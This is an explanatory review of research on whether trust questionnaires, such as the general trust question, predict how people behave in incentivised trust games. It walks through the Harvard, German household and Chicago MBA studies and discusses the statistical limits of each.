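# Do trust questionnaires predict trust-game behaviour in people and in AI agents?

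## What trust questionnaires and trust games measure

In economics and psychology, trust is a willingness to depend on other people who could take advantage of it. Researchers mostly measure it with questionnaires, which ask people how much they trust others, and with trust games, in which a player can pass money to a stranger who is free to keep it. Researchers have not settled whether people's answers predict their behaviour in the games. The same question now arises for AI agents, meaning language models that make choices, for example as players in a game.

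Doubts about whether trust questionnaires predict behaviour in trust games go back at least to *Measuring Trust* (Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues, 2000), which found that answers to standard survey questions barely predicted how much money people sent. Such a result could have several explanations, most of which concern what the questionnaires and games record.

### The general trust question and longer scales

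Much of what survey researchers know about trust comes from one item, the general trust question. It asks respondents which of two views they hold, generally speaking: that most people can be trusted, or that "you can't be too careful" with others. Its origin is a little unclear. Uslaner, in *The Generalized Trust Questions in the 2006 ANES Pilot Study*, traces it to Rosenberg's 1956 surveys of American college students, where it was part of a misanthropy scale. Lin and Gelfand, in *Do Conceptualizations and Measures of Trust Reflect a WEIRD Bias?*, credit Noelle-Neumann, who worked in Germany in 1948. The General Social Survey has included the question in the United States since 1972, and the World Values Survey has used it across countries since 1981. The question is about strangers, or at least about nobody in particular, which ought to make it a good match for a game against an anonymous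 partner.

The classic version of the trust question allows two answers. Other surveys use a scale from 0 to 10, as does the General Social Survey's 2024 item *trppl*. The format can affect how people answer. Uslaner describes a Romanian survey that put both versions to the same people and found only moderate agreement between them (a rank correlation of about .4), largely because people who had chosen "can't be too careful" were almost three times as likely as the trusting ones to choose the middle of the longer scale. Answers to the two-option question were fairly stable in an American panel, where 75 per cent of people gave the same answer in 2004 and 2006. But the panel split about evenly between the two answers, and random answers would have matched about half the time.

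A trust scale combines several items into one score. A common short scale adds two questions to the general trust question: whether most people would take advantage of you or try to be fair, and whether people mostly try to be helpful or look out for themselves. Safra, Lettinga and colleagues (2022), in *Variability in repeated economic games*, put the three answers on a common scale and averaged them. Averaging tends to reduce the effect of a misreading or a passing mood on any one item. Uslaner doubts that this works for these items, because respondents interpret the fairness and helpfulness questions differently from the trust question, and answers to the three have followed different trends over the years.

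Longer scales also cover more topics. UBC Sauder's *Trust in People*, a catalogue entry for an inventory by the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi, lists 30 items in six groups. Six of the items measure general trust ("Most people are basically honest"), but others concern caution, the value of a good reputation, or the respondent's own honesty ("I am trustworthy"). GESIS's *Interpersonal Trust Short Scale (KUSIV3)* takes about 30 seconds and has only three items, including the statement that you can't rely on anyone these days. *Qualitative Meta-analysis of Propensity to trust measurement* counts 26 scales across 179 studies. Most measure belief in the good nature of people, but some also cover institutions, social roles or cautiousness, so two studies that both report a "trust score" may have measured different things.

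### The trust game

Most researchers use a game from Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (1995), which calls it the investment game. Two strangers in separate rooms start with $10 each and never learn who the other is. The sender decides how much of their $10 to pass on, from nothing to the whole sum. This amount, called the transfer, is the behavioural measure of trust. The experimenter triples the transfer, and the recipient decides how much of the tripled money to send back. The share returned measures trustworthiness. The game has only one round, and the players cannot make contracts or punish each other. Their choices are incentivised, meaning that they affect how much money the players take home.

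Suppose the sender passes $5. The recipient gets $15 on top of the original $10, so the sender now has $5 and the recipient has $25. If the recipient sends back $7, the sender finishes with $12 and the recipient with $18, and both are better off than when they started. If the recipient sends back nothing, the sender keeps $5 and the recipient $25. Each dollar passed adds $2 to the pair's total, but the recipient alone decides how much to send back.

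If both players cared only about their own money, and each knew this about the other, the sender would pass nothing because the recipient would keep everything. The original experiment used 32 pairs of Minnesota undergraduates. According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a summary in an online handbook of experimental economics, 30 of the 32 senders did pass something, and the average transfer was $5.16. Among the 28 recipients whose partner had passed more than a dollar, 12 gave back a dollar or nothing, and another 12 gave back more than the partner had passed. On average, the senders lost about 50 cents.

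Later experiments have produced similar averages. *Cultures of Kindness*, a meta-analysis by Johnson and Mislin, pooled the results of 84 runs of the game with almost 12,000 players in 29 countries. On average, senders passed 50.9 per cent of their endowment, and recipients returned 36.5 per cent of the money available to them (based on 75 of the runs). Transfers varied widely between experiments, with a mean of 9 per cent of the endowment in one and 89 per cent in another. Roughly two fifths of the variation was associated with differences in procedure. For example, senders passed a smaller share when the stakes were higher and when the recipient also started with money.

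*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011), an expanded version of the analysis, covers 162 runs and more than 23,000 players. The amount transferred depended on whether the experimenter paid everyone or only a random few, and on whether the partner was a person or a simulation. The effect of the partner is relevant to any game in which one side is software.

### When sending pays

Whether a transfer pays is a matter of arithmetic once the recipient's behaviour is known. Let E be the sender's endowment, s the transfer, m the multiplier and p the share of the multiplied money that the recipient returns. The sender keeps E − s and gets back p of ms, and so ends with

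E − s + mps = E + (mp − 1)s.

If the amount passed is multiplied by m and the receiver returns a share p, each dollar passed changes the sender's final sum by mp − 1 dollars. A sender who cares only about expected money should therefore pass everything if p is greater than 1/m and nothing if p is smaller. The break-even share is one third when the amount is tripled and one half when it is doubled, which some experimenters do because it is cheaper.

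In the $10 game with tripling, a sender who expects to get back 40 per cent of the tripled money expects to finish with $12 after passing all $10. A sender who expects 30 per cent back would expect to finish with $9, and so does better to keep the $10.

Real recipients return close to that break-even share. At the meta-analytic average of 36.5 per cent, a sender whose money is tripled gets back about $1.10 for each dollar passed. In the original experiment, recipients returned only about 30 per cent of what reached them, so senders lost money on average. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) quotes the economist Colin Camerer's judgement that a return to trust of "around zero" is a fairly robust finding. This makes it difficult for any questionnaire to predict what people will send. Someone who expects 30 per cent back and someone who expects 37 per cent have nearly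 the same opinion of strangers and would probably give the same answer to the general trust question, but if they cared only about money, the first would pass nothing and the second would pass everything.

In practice, 25 of the 32 original senders passed something in between. Some of them may have been calculating, because p can vary with the amount passed. Senders who passed $5 got back $7.17 on average, nearly half of the tripled money, while those who passed $10 got back $10.20, about a third. A sender who foresaw these returns would have done best to pass $5. But much of what senders do has other causes.

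### Belief, risk and generosity

Ashraf et al. asked senders how much they expected to get back, and these expectations explained most of the variation in transfers, according to the review *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019). Yet only 36 per cent of the 159 senders who passed any money expected to get back more than they had passed.

People may send money in a trust game out of generosity, since each dollar they give up provides the recipient with three. James Cox tested this by having one group play the ordinary game and another play a version in which the recipient could send nothing back. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi report that the average transfer was $5.97 in the ordinary game and $3.63 when no return was possible, so about three fifths of it remained without any prospect of repayment. Chaudhuri and Gangadharan later made the same kind of comparison and found averages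 of $4.33 and about $1.35, which puts the share closer to a third. The share differed between the two experiments, but it was too large to ignore in both.

Standard tests of caution with lotteries have mostly failed to predict how much senders pass, although cautious people might be expected to pass less. A possible reason is that losing money to a person feels different from losing it to chance. Bohnet and Zeckhauser built a game in which the sender could take a safe 10, or take a risk that paid 15 if the recipient proved trustworthy and 8 if not. They asked senders for the lowest chance of a good outcome at which they would take the risk. On expected money alone, senders should accept any chance above two in seven. Senders demanded better odds when a person decided the outcome than when a lottery did, which the researchers called betrayal aversion.

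Fetchenhauer and Dunning found the reverse. They offered participants a 46 per cent chance of turning $5 into $10. When the outcome depended on another person, 54 per cent took the gamble, compared with only 29 per cent when it was a lottery. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi point to differences in design that might explain the conflicting results, though they don't consider the question settled. One difference is that a partner who wasn't trusted got nothing in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's game but a decent payoff in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's.

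Two people with the same opinion of strangers can pass quite different amounts because one is more generous or more afraid of being cheated. The general trust question appears to ask only about that opinion, so even a perfectly accurate answer could predict only part of what someone passes.

### Correlation, noise and sample size

Studies usually report the link between a questionnaire and a game as a correlation, r, which ranges from −1 to 1. At 1 the two measures have a perfect positive linear relationship, at 0 they have no linear relationship, and below 0 one tends to fall as the other rises. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other, so a correlation of .40 accounts for 16 per cent. A questionnaire's predictive validity is how well its score forecasts behaviour measured separately, and researchers generally use r to measure it.

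Noise pulls this number towards zero. People misread items, get distracted, or pass $4 on a day when they might as well have passed $6. Reliability is the share of a measure's variation that is not noise of this kind, and one way to estimate it is to give the same people the same task twice and correlate the results. Charles Spearman described the effect on correlations in 1904. If the errors in the two measures are independent,

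observed r = true r × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

Suppose, using invented figures, that the true correlation between trust and transfers is .40, and that the reliability of the questionnaire is .5 and that of the game .6. The observed correlation will tend to be about .40 × √(.5 × .6), or .22. Measurement error alone therefore reduces the share of variation accounted for from 16 per cent to about 5.

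Cloléry, Hollard and colleagues (2022), in *Should we trust measures of trust?*, had 155 students at CREST, a French research centre, answer the general trust question and play the trust game, then do both again about 15 minutes later. Noise made up 5 per cent of the variation in the answers and 15 per cent of the variation in transfers. The measures' reliabilities were therefore .95 and .85, which would reduce a true correlation of .40 only to .36.

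The researchers treat their figures as lower bounds because the participants were engineering students in a quiet laboratory, with little time to forget their first choice. Among the students who scored low on both reasoning and effort, noise in the transfers reached 37 per cent. Still, they conclude that noise alone cannot explain why some experiments find a correlation near zero. If half the variation in both measures were noise, the true correlation would be twice the observed one, so an observed correlation of .02 would imply a true correlation of .04. In their own sample, the correlations among stated trust, transfers and returns were between .38 and .56.

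Behaviour in the game appears less stable over longer periods. Safra and colleagues planned for 275 British respondents to rate, every other day for three weeks, how much they wanted to play with each of 16 simulated partners. The ratings changed considerably between sessions, while answers to the three-item trust scale stayed much the same. Unlike players in Berg and colleagues' game, respondents knew the odds that each partner would share. The results still suggest that a single transfer is weak evidence of how a person usually behaves, and that averaging over many rounds should give a fairer comparison with a questionnaire that asks about people "generally speaking".

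Even if two measures were unrelated, a small group of people would show some correlation by chance. Halving the typical size of these chance correlations takes about four times as many people. By the usual convention, a correlation is distinguishable from zero only if chance would produce one as large less than one time in twenty. To meet that standard, a correlation must exceed about .42 in a study of 22 people, about .31 with 40 people, and about .10 with 400.

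The sample sizes of 22 and 40 come from two earlier studies of whether choices in economic games are stable over time. The smaller study found stable choices and the larger did not, and Safra and colleagues warn against generalising from either.

A study can pass the threshold occasionally and still lack the statistical power to detect an effect reliably. To have an 80% chance of detecting the illustration's correlation of .22, a study needs about 160 participants. It would need fewer than 50 to have the same chance of detecting the noise-free correlation of .40.

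## The Harvard experiment that found almost no link

In the 1990s, economists and political scientists began using answers to the general trust question to explain why some countries grow faster or have less corrupt governments than others. It was less clear whether people who gave the trusting answer behaved differently from those who didn't. In 1995 the political scientist Robert Putnam complained that he had found no good behavioural measure of trust to compare with the surveys. Edward Glaeser, David Laibson, José Scheinkman and Christine Soutter tried to supply one in *Measuring Trust* by giving the same students a survey and two tasks with real money. *Trust and cooperative behavior*, a later study of data-sharing, counts *Measuring Trust* among the first studies of the link between trust and behaviour, and attributes some later research to its controversial result.

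### A survey, a game and a dropped envelope

The researchers recruited students from Harvard's introductory economics course. In the first stage, 258 of them filled in an anonymous survey of 137 questions. It contained twelve measures of trusting attitudes, including the general trust question, two statements about strangers, and two long trust scales from psychology. It also asked about three kinds of past behaviour: how often students lent money to friends, lent friends their belongings, and left their room doors unlocked when nobody was home. About 44 per cent said that most people can be trusted.

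Three to four weeks later, 196 of the students came to a classroom to play. The delay made them less likely to remember their answers and try to act consistently with them.

The most important difference from the original trust game was that the partners met before playing. Students who arrived together could play together, and the experimenters paired the others in order of arrival. Each pair listed the friends they had in common, about a dozen on average, and then separated to make their decisions. The researchers wanted some pairs to know each other well and others hardly at all, so that they could study the effect of social ties.

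The sender received $15, and the experimenters doubled whatever the sender passed to the recipient. They didn't triple it, as is usual, because they expected partners who had met to be generous, and if everyone passed the full $15 there would be no differences between senders to explain. In half the pairs, the recipient could first promise to return at least as much as the sender passed. Nearly all of those recipients promised, but this had no detectable effect on how much senders passed.

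In the second task, each student addressed an envelope containing $10 to themselves, and an assistant was to drop it in a public place. The students stated how much the envelope was worth to them in each of fifteen situations, which differed in place, time of day, and whether the envelope had a stamp and a seal. Students should give higher values if they expect a passer-by to post the envelope rather than keep the money.

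To encourage students to state honest values, the experimenters drew a random sum of money. If it was higher than the student's stated value, the student got the sum, and if it was lower, the assistant dropped the envelope. Suppose a student thinks the envelope is worth $6. If they say $8 and the draw is $7, they get the envelope when they would have preferred the cash. If they say $4 and the draw is $5, they get the cash when they would have preferred the envelope. They therefore do best to say $6. Students sensibly gave lower values when the envelope had no stamp (by $2.50 on average) or no seal (by about $2).

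### What predicted trusting choices

After adjusting for sex, race, year of study and a few other characteristics, senders who had said that most people can be trusted passed 22 cents more than senders who had said you can't be too careful. The standard error, which indicates how much the estimate would vary from one sample to another, was $1.02. In the envelope task, the trusting group stated values 20 cents higher, with a standard error of 26 cents.

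Ten of the twelve attitude measures, including both long scales, had no significant relation to transfers, and ten had none to the envelope values. The exceptions were the statements about strangers. Senders who disagreed with the statement that you can't trust strangers anymore passed $2.21 more than those who agreed.

Past behaviour also predicted transfers better than general attitudes did. The researchers combined the questions about lending and unlocked doors into an index, which had a correlation of .22 with transfers. The table gives correlations before adjustment for other characteristics. A positive figure means that more trusting answers went with more trusting choices.

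| Survey measure | Correlation with transfer (92–95 senders) | Correlation with envelope value (180–186 students) |
|---|---|---|
| General trust question | .01 | .06 |
| Three-question trust index | −.06 | .07 |
| Can't trust strangers anymore (disagree) | .19 | .19 |
| Index of past trusting behaviour | .22 | .15 |

The three-question index combines the general trust question with the ones about fairness and helpfulness.

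The correlation between the two tasks was only .16, which was not significant, even though the students did both on the same day and both involved relying on someone else with money at stake. If one trusting choice predicts another so poorly, a general question asked weeks earlier seems unlikely to predict either much better.

### How much the null result can rule out

A 95 per cent confidence interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, and it extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. For the 22 cents, it runs from about $1.80 less to $2.20 more. An effect at the upper end would be substantial, at nearly half a standard deviation of the transfers, and about as large as the $2.21 for the statement about strangers. The experiment therefore can't show that the general trust question is useless, or even that it is worse than the more specific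 one.

*Measuring Trust* acknowledges that its sample was too small to exclude a weak positive relationship. With 95 senders, an observed correlation of .01 is compatible with true values from about −.19 to .21. With the 93 senders in the 22-cent comparison, a correlation must exceed about .20 to count as significant. If the true correlation were exactly .20, the experiment had about a 50 per cent chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would have taken about 194 senders.

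A correlation of that size is quite plausible. *Polymorphism of the Oxytocin Receptor Gene Modulates Behavioral and Attitudinal Trust*, a genetic study with more than 400 participants, found a correlation of .21 between general trusting attitudes and behaviour in a trust game.

Another problem was that, despite the doubling, 68 of the 96 senders (71 per cent) passed the full $15. The other 28 passed about $6 on average. A student who was barely willing to pass $15 looks the same in the data as one who would have passed $50, so most of the information about differences in trust had to come from the 28 who passed less.

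The size of this effect depends on how much people would have sent without the limit. If those amounts had followed a bell curve and had a correlation of .20 with the trust question, recording the top 71 per cent as $15 would have reduced the correlation to about .15. An experiment with 93 senders would detect a correlation that small only about three times in ten.

An earlier version of the paper, *What Is Social Capital?* (Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues, 1999), reports that the conclusions were the same when the analyses were rerun with a Tobit model, a statistical method that treats a transfer of $15 as "$15 or more". This method can correct an estimate that the limit has made too small, but it can't determine how much each of the 68 would have passed without the limit, so the uncertainty remains.

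Transfers were probably high partly because the partners had met. Students who had known their partner longer tended to pass more, by about 80 cents for each additional eight months, although this was only marginally significant. A student playing with a friend may pass $15 whatever they think of people in general.

The envelope task is a better test in these respects. Its values did not visibly pile up at either end, nearly twice as many students contributed data, and a stranger would normally find the envelope. Even so, the correlation with the general trust question was .06, with a confidence interval from about −.08 to .21. Together, the two tasks are fairly good evidence against a strong link, but they provide little evidence against a weak one.

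### Were the two successes luck?

With twelve attitude measures, some could reach significance by chance. If none were related to transfers, each would have a one in twenty chance of doing so. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 46 per cent, and of two or more about 12 per cent. The tests were not independent, because people who give a trusting answer to one question tend to give trusting answers to others, so these figures are only a rough guide.

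The researchers raised the possibility that these results were due to luck and gave reasons to doubt it. They noted that the two successful statements had similar content, which would be an odd coincidence if both had succeeded by luck. But people tend to answer similar statements similarly, so a lucky result on one makes a lucky result on the other more likely.

Their second argument is better. When they separated pairs of strangers from pairs of friends, the statements predicted transfers only between strangers. A real measure of trust in strangers should show this pattern, and there is no particular reason for a chance result to do so, although the check divides an already small sample. The third piece of evidence, that both statements also predicted envelope values, is the most convincing. Students who disagreed that you can't trust strangers anymore valued the envelopes 68 cents higher.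 A simple correlation that large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred, though a strict correction for twelve tests would require about one in 240.

The correlations in the 1999 version are less encouraging. Across all pairs, the first statement had a correlation of .19 with transfers, just short of significance. The second, which says that it is better to be cautious before trusting strangers, had a correlation of .03. Glaeser and colleagues nevertheless describe both as predictors of transfers between strangers, so the second must predict them only when the analysis adjusts for other characteristics or leaves out the friends.

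The evidence for the past-behaviour index is also weaker than its correlation of .22 implies. The confidence interval runs from about .02 to .41, and the effect fell just short of significance once the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. Leaving the door unlocked had the strongest correlation with transfers (.23), followed by lending belongings (.17) and lending money (.09). The low correlation for lending money is a little surprising, since the game involved handing over money.

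### The answers predicted trustworthiness

The survey predicted recipients' behaviour better than senders'. Recipients returned 45.5 per cent of the doubled money on average, slightly less than the half that senders needed to break even. The three-question trust index correlated at .34 with the share returned, with a confidence interval from about .14 to .51. After adjusting for the amount passed and other characteristics, recipients who had said that most people can be trusted returned a share about 11 percentage points higher than the others.

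Most of this seems to come from the question about whether people try to be fair. In the 1999 version, its correlation with the share returned was .32, compared with .19 for the general trust question.

Students' ratings of their own trustworthiness did not predict how much they returned. The average rating for the statement "I am trustworthy" was 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 6. Students who gave higher ratings returned slightly less, but the difference was not significant. *Measuring Trust* therefore recommends finding out whether a person is trustworthy by asking whether they trust others.

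The researchers suggested that the false consensus effect, people's tendency to overestimate how much others resemble them, could explain this result. Someone who would return the money assumes that most people would too, and so reports trusting them. If they are right, answers to the general trust question partly reflect the respondent's own trustworthiness. Data from Germany later challenged this explanation.

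If the explanation is right, however, the lack of a link between trust answers and transfers is more puzzling. People who think others are trustworthy should expect more money back, and should therefore pass more. The $15 limit on transfers may have hidden this difference. Senders may also have paid little attention to how much they were likely to get back. Recipients returned a share about 17 percentage points lower when their partner came from a different country, yet senders passed only about 22 cents less to foreign partners, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that some senders may not have foreseen the lower returns, perhaps because the game was new to them.

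### Why a general answer might not predict a particular act

The researchers' first explanation for the weak link is that the general trust question is vague. Two students may answer differently because they disagree about how honest people are, have different people in mind when they read "most people", or mean different things by trust. Some may also have had better experiences because they are good at getting others to treat them well. All of these differences affect the answers, but only some should affect what a student does with $15.

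*Attitude-Behavior Relations* (Ajzen and Fishbein, 1977) offers a related explanation from psychology. It reviewed studies of whether attitudes predict behaviour, and described both by their target, action, context and time. It found strong relations only when the attitude and the behaviour matched closely on at least the target and the action. An opinion about religion, for example, is a poor match for attending a service next Sunday.

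The general trust question is a poor match for the sender's decision in both target and action. It concerns most people, while the sender's partner was a fellow student they had just met or already knew. It also mentions no action, while the sender had to decide whether to hand over money. The statements about strangers match the target when the partner is a stranger, and the researchers found that they predicted transfers only in that case. The lending questions match the action more closely, and because they concern friends, they also suit a game in which many partners had friends in common.

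The mismatch explanation implies that general attitudes should predict broad patterns of behaviour. According to *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (2021), a review chapter, general attitudes are related to such patterns but not to specific acts, and predicting a specific act requires measuring the person's attitude to that act. A fairer test of the general trust question might follow people for months and record whether they lend things, accept promises and leave doors unlocked. The Harvard experiment measured only one kind of decision, and averaging fifteen envelope values reduces noise but doesn't broaden the measure.

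The researchers also considered that students might have answered according to what they believed people ought to think. They cite work by the psychologist David McClelland and colleagues in which people's statements about how much they valued achievement appeared to reflect social norms and did not predict their efforts to achieve. An indirect measure of the motive to achieve, based on judges' ratings of patterns in people's thoughts, did predict behaviour.

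Limited self-knowledge could have a similar effect. If much of the thinking behind a decision is unconscious, a student may sincerely report trusting people and still keep the money. This would help explain why questions about past behaviour predicted better, since remembering whether you lock your door takes less insight than judging how trusting you are.

The last possibility is that students shaped their answers to make a good impression. The survey was anonymous, which should have reduced the temptation, but the ratings for "I am trustworthy" were so high that some exaggeration seems likely. It is less obvious why anyone would exaggerate their trust in others, since "you can't be too careful" is a respectable answer, and more than half the students gave it.

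The explanations based on norms, poor self-knowledge and self-presentation all imply that the answers contain little information about the person who gives them. That is hard to reconcile with the correlation of .34 between the trust index and the money recipients returned. The mismatch explanation is consistent with that correlation, because answers can be informative about a person and still predict a single transfer poorly. But the experiment did not test the explanations against each other, and it could hardly have done so when so few senders sent less than the $15 limit.

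## What people's answers to the trust question reflect

Harvard students who gave trusting answers returned more money as recipients but sent hardly any more as senders. Two years later, a study of German households reported the reverse: people who gave trusting answers sent more but returned hardly any more. Economists in Chicago then tried to explain both results by separating what senders expect of other people from what they choose to do given those expectations.

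### The German households

In *A Nation-Wide Laboratory*, Fehr, Fischbacher and colleagues (2002) doubted that results from Harvard undergraduates would hold for people in general. They added a trust game to a household survey in the summer of 2002. Interviewers questioned 442 people aged 16 and over, and 429 of them agreed to play. The sample closely resembled that of a much larger national survey in age, sex, household size and region.

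Both players started with €10. The experimenters doubled whatever the sender passed and whatever the recipient sent back, so a sender gained if the recipient sent back more than half of what the sender had passed. Players wrote down their decisions in private, sealed them in an envelope, and received their earnings later by post.

The survey replaced the usual two-option general trust question with three statements, and people said how far they agreed with each: that in general one can trust people, that these days you can't rely on anybody else, and that it is better to be careful with strangers before trusting them. The researchers combined the answers into one score. They also used the Harvard questions about lending to friends and leaving the door unlocked.

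| Survey measure | Rank correlation with transfer | Senders |
|---|---|---|
| Past trusting behaviour (lending, unlocked doors) | .29 | 213 |
| Has benefited from a stranger's generosity | .15 | 213 |
| Three statements about trusting people | .14 | 211 |
| Belief that people are fair and helpful | .11 | 212 |
| Trust in particular people, such as family and neighbours | .02 | 164 |

The first three correlations were significant. None of the measures significantly predicted how much recipients sent back.

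Both studies are compatible with the same weak link between answers to trust questions and transfers. The German correlation of .14 accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in transfers, and its confidence interval runs from about zero to .27. The Harvard estimate for the general trust question was .01, with an interval that reached .21. In both studies, past behaviour predicted transfers better than general attitudes did. The German experiment was more likely to detect a weak link, because it had more than twice as many senders and only 11 per cent of them sent the maximum, compared with 71 per cent at Harvard.

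The evidence on trustworthiness is also thin. It comes from an analysis of 141 recipients, where the estimate for belief in people's fairness and helpfulness was positive but only slightly larger than its standard error. The fairness question best predicted returns at Harvard, and the German data don't rule out a similar link. The doubling of returns also makes them harder to interpret, because a recipient could give the sender €2 at a cost of €1, and some may have done so out of generosity rather than because the sender had trusted them.

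### Measuring expectations separately

*Understanding Trust* (Sapienza, Toldra-Simats and Zingales, 2013) argues that how much a sender transfers depends on both the sender's belief about how much recipients will return and the sender's preferences, such as caution and generosity. Under the definition it adopts, only the belief is trust. An earlier version (Sapienza, Toldra and Zingales, 2007) compares the results with those from Harvard and Germany at greater length.

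The participants were MBA students at the University of Chicago, who played as part of a compulsory class. Of the 544 who played, 502 let the researchers use their data. In an online survey about a week earlier, 54 per cent had said that most people can be trusted.

In the game, the sender started with $50 and the recipient with nothing, and the experimenters tripled the transfer. Each student made three decisions, without learning anything about other people's choices in between:

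1. As a sender, they chose how much to pass, in multiples of $5.
2. For each possible transfer from $5 to $50, they stated how much they expected the recipient to return.
3. As a recipient with a different partner, they stated how much they would return for each possible transfer.

A guess in the second step could earn $10 if it missed the true return by no more than 10 per cent of the tripled money. After a transfer of $50, for example, the recipient had $150, so the guess had to be within $15 of the true return. This rule doesn't always reward people for stating their average expectation. Students who thought that half of recipients would return $75 and the other half nothing would expect $37.50 on average, but by their own reckoning that guess could never win, while a guess of either $75 or $0 would win half the time.

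Two other tasks measured preferences. One measured caution by having students choose repeatedly between a certain sum and an even chance of $200 or nothing. The other measured concern about others by putting students in groups of eight, where each member could keep $50 or contribute it to a common pot. Each contribution paid every member $15, so the contributor lost $35 and the other seven gained $105 in total. Students said whether they would contribute for each possible number of other contributors, so they didn't have to guess what the others would do.

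### Two senders with the same belief

To see why the distinction matters, suppose Anna and Ben each have $50 they can pass to a recipient, and the experimenter triples whatever they pass. Both believe that two thirds of recipients would return 60 per cent of the tripled money and the rest would keep everything. On average, they expect to get 40 per cent of it back, which is more than the one third they need to break even.

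Anna doesn't mind risk and passes all $50. She has a two-in-three chance of finishing with $90 and a one-in-three chance of finishing with nothing, for an average of $60. Ben hates the thought of losing everything, so he passes $10. He will finish with either $58 or $40, for an average of $52.

Anna and Ben can both truthfully say that most people can be trusted, yet Anna passes five times as much as Ben. Generosity also affects how much people pass. Clara thinks most recipients would keep the money, and says you can't be too careful. She still passes $20, twice as much as Ben, because she likes the idea of a stranger getting $60.

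### What the Chicago students' answers tracked

The students passed $18.82 on average. Those who expected more back, tolerated more risk or were readier to contribute to the common pot tended to pass more. An increase of one standard deviation in the return expected from a $50 transfer was associated with a 24 per cent larger transfer, and the same increase in risk tolerance with a 17 per cent larger one. This is good evidence that beliefs and preferences both matter, although the three measures together accounted for only about 14 per cent of the variation.

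Students' expectations about small transfers, of $15 or less, did not predict how much they passed. Sapienza and colleagues suggest that small transfers are closer to charity than to trust, since a sender who passes $12.50 or less still has at least as much as the recipient. In the 2007 version, they instead suggested that expectations about small transfers reflect how recipients might punish a stingy sender, but the experiment tested neither explanation.

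The general trust question had a correlation of .12 with transfers, close to the German figure. After the researchers adjusted for caution and willingness to contribute, students who gave the trusting answer passed $2.49 more than the others, with a standard error of $1.42. Adjusting for the return each student expected as well reduced the difference to $1.59. It should have fallen to about zero if trusting answers predicted transfers only through expectations and the researchers had measured expectations perfectly. The remaining difference could easily be chance, so trusting answers may still predict transfers only through expectations, but this analysis doesn't show that they do.

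Students who gave trusting answers expected more money back from large transfers. According to the 2007 version, they expected about $7 more from a transfer of $50, for which a typical student expected about $60 back. There was no detectable difference for transfers of $25 or less. Even at $50, the trust answer, caution and willingness to cooperate together accounted for only 2 per cent of the variation in expected returns, so a person's answer to the trust question is a poor guide to how much they expect a recipient to return.

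The researchers blamed noise in the trust question, and tried to correct for it using two other survey questions, about how likely a stranger would be to return a lost wallet containing $1,000 and how confident students were that a university housing lottery would be fair. Using only the part of the trust answers that these two questions could predict, they estimated that the trusting group expected 50 per cent more back from a $50 transfer. The correction assumes that the two questions are related to expected returns only through whatever the trust question measures. That is doubtful for the wallet question, which is itself about strangers' honesty.

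The wallet item's correlation with transfers was −.02, which is also some evidence against the idea that beliefs about strangers drive transfers. A possible reason for the low correlation is that the students played with classmates, whom they may have considered more or less honest than a passer-by in Chicago.

Sapienza and colleagues also concluded in 2007 that questions about past trusting behaviour are better at capturing preferences, but their own survey had no such questions, so they relied on the German results. When Fehr and colleagues adjusted for the amount each sender expected back, the estimate for past behaviour fell by about an eighth and stayed significant. The estimate for the statements about trusting people fell by about a fifth and was no longer significant. This is weak evidence that the questions measure different things, because the two declines are similar and the estimate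 for the trust statements was only just significant before the adjustment. People who often lend things may be more generous, as the preference account implies, but they may also just be in the habit of relying on others.

Later studies disagree about the trust question. In *Trust as a decision under ambiguity*, Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2019) had 182 participants in Rotterdam choose between bets on their partner's behaviour and lotteries with known odds. The researchers used these choices to measure separately how trustworthy participants thought their partner was and how much they disliked not knowing the odds. People with more optimistic beliefs about their partner scored higher on the three-question trust scale. Those who disliked unknown odds were less likely to trust their partner, but did not score significantly lower on the scale.

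Thöni, Tyran and Wengström (2012), in *Microfoundations of Social Capital*, reached the opposite conclusion from a large internet experiment in Denmark. Participants decided how much to contribute to a common fund, and the experiment measured their willingness to cooperate separately from their beliefs about whether others would. Answers to the general trust question reflected willingness to cooperate more than beliefs. Answers to the question about whether people try to be fair seemed to be linked to contributions through beliefs instead. The experiment was not a trust game, and people may think differently about contributing to a group than about relying on one person. But the results are direct evidence against treating the general trust question as a pure measure of belief.

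### Judging others by oneself

Trust answers predict how much the respondent returns, which is odd if they reflect beliefs about other people. Sapienza and colleagues favour an explanation that the Harvard researchers had also suggested, the false consensus effect. On this account, people judge others by themselves, so those who would return the money expect others to do the same.

Every student in the Chicago experiment played both roles, so what they expected from others could be compared with what they would return themselves. The amounts they would return accounted for 31 to 38 per cent of the variation in what they expected from others, depending on the size of the transfer. Students who expected a dollar more from others returned about 60 cents more themselves.

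Trusting answers also predicted returns, as they had at Harvard. After a transfer of $50, students who said most people can be trusted returned about $59, compared with $48 for the others. This corresponds to a correlation of about .18, close to the .19 for the general trust question at Harvard. For transfers of $25 or less, there was again no detectable difference.

In the 2007 version, the trusting group expected about $7 more back from a $50 transfer, but the difference shrank to less than $2 after adjustment for what each student would return. The trust answers therefore added little to what could be predicted about students' expectations from their own behaviour as recipients. This is what one would expect if people judge others by themselves. It would also fit the Danish finding if trust answers mainly reflect how cooperative the respondent is and cooperative people happen to expect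 more of others.

The strong link between expectations and returns is well established, but its cause is less certain. People may return whatever they think is normal, in which case their beliefs about others shape their behaviour rather than the reverse. The order of the tasks may also have strengthened the link, because all the students filled in a table of the returns they expected from others immediately before filling in their own. Some may have copied their earlier figures or tried to be consistent.

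Other evidence makes it more plausible that people judge others by themselves. In *Trust, Values, and False Consensus*, Butler, Giuliano and Guiso (2015) found that more trustworthy players had more optimistic beliefs about other players, even after substantial opportunities to learn how others behaved. In an earlier version of the study, they report the same difference between players who were judging the same pool of potential partners. They also traced people's trustworthiness to values their parents had taught them, which suggests that their trustworthiness came before their beliefs about the other players.

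### Why Germany might be different

Judging others by oneself makes sense when they are similar. Sapienza and colleagues use this to explain why answers to the trust question predicted trustworthiness at Harvard and Chicago but not in Germany. An MBA student can reasonably use their own behaviour to predict how other MBA students will act. A pensioner in a German village has less reason to assume that a random German would act as they do, so their beliefs about others need not match their own trustworthiness.

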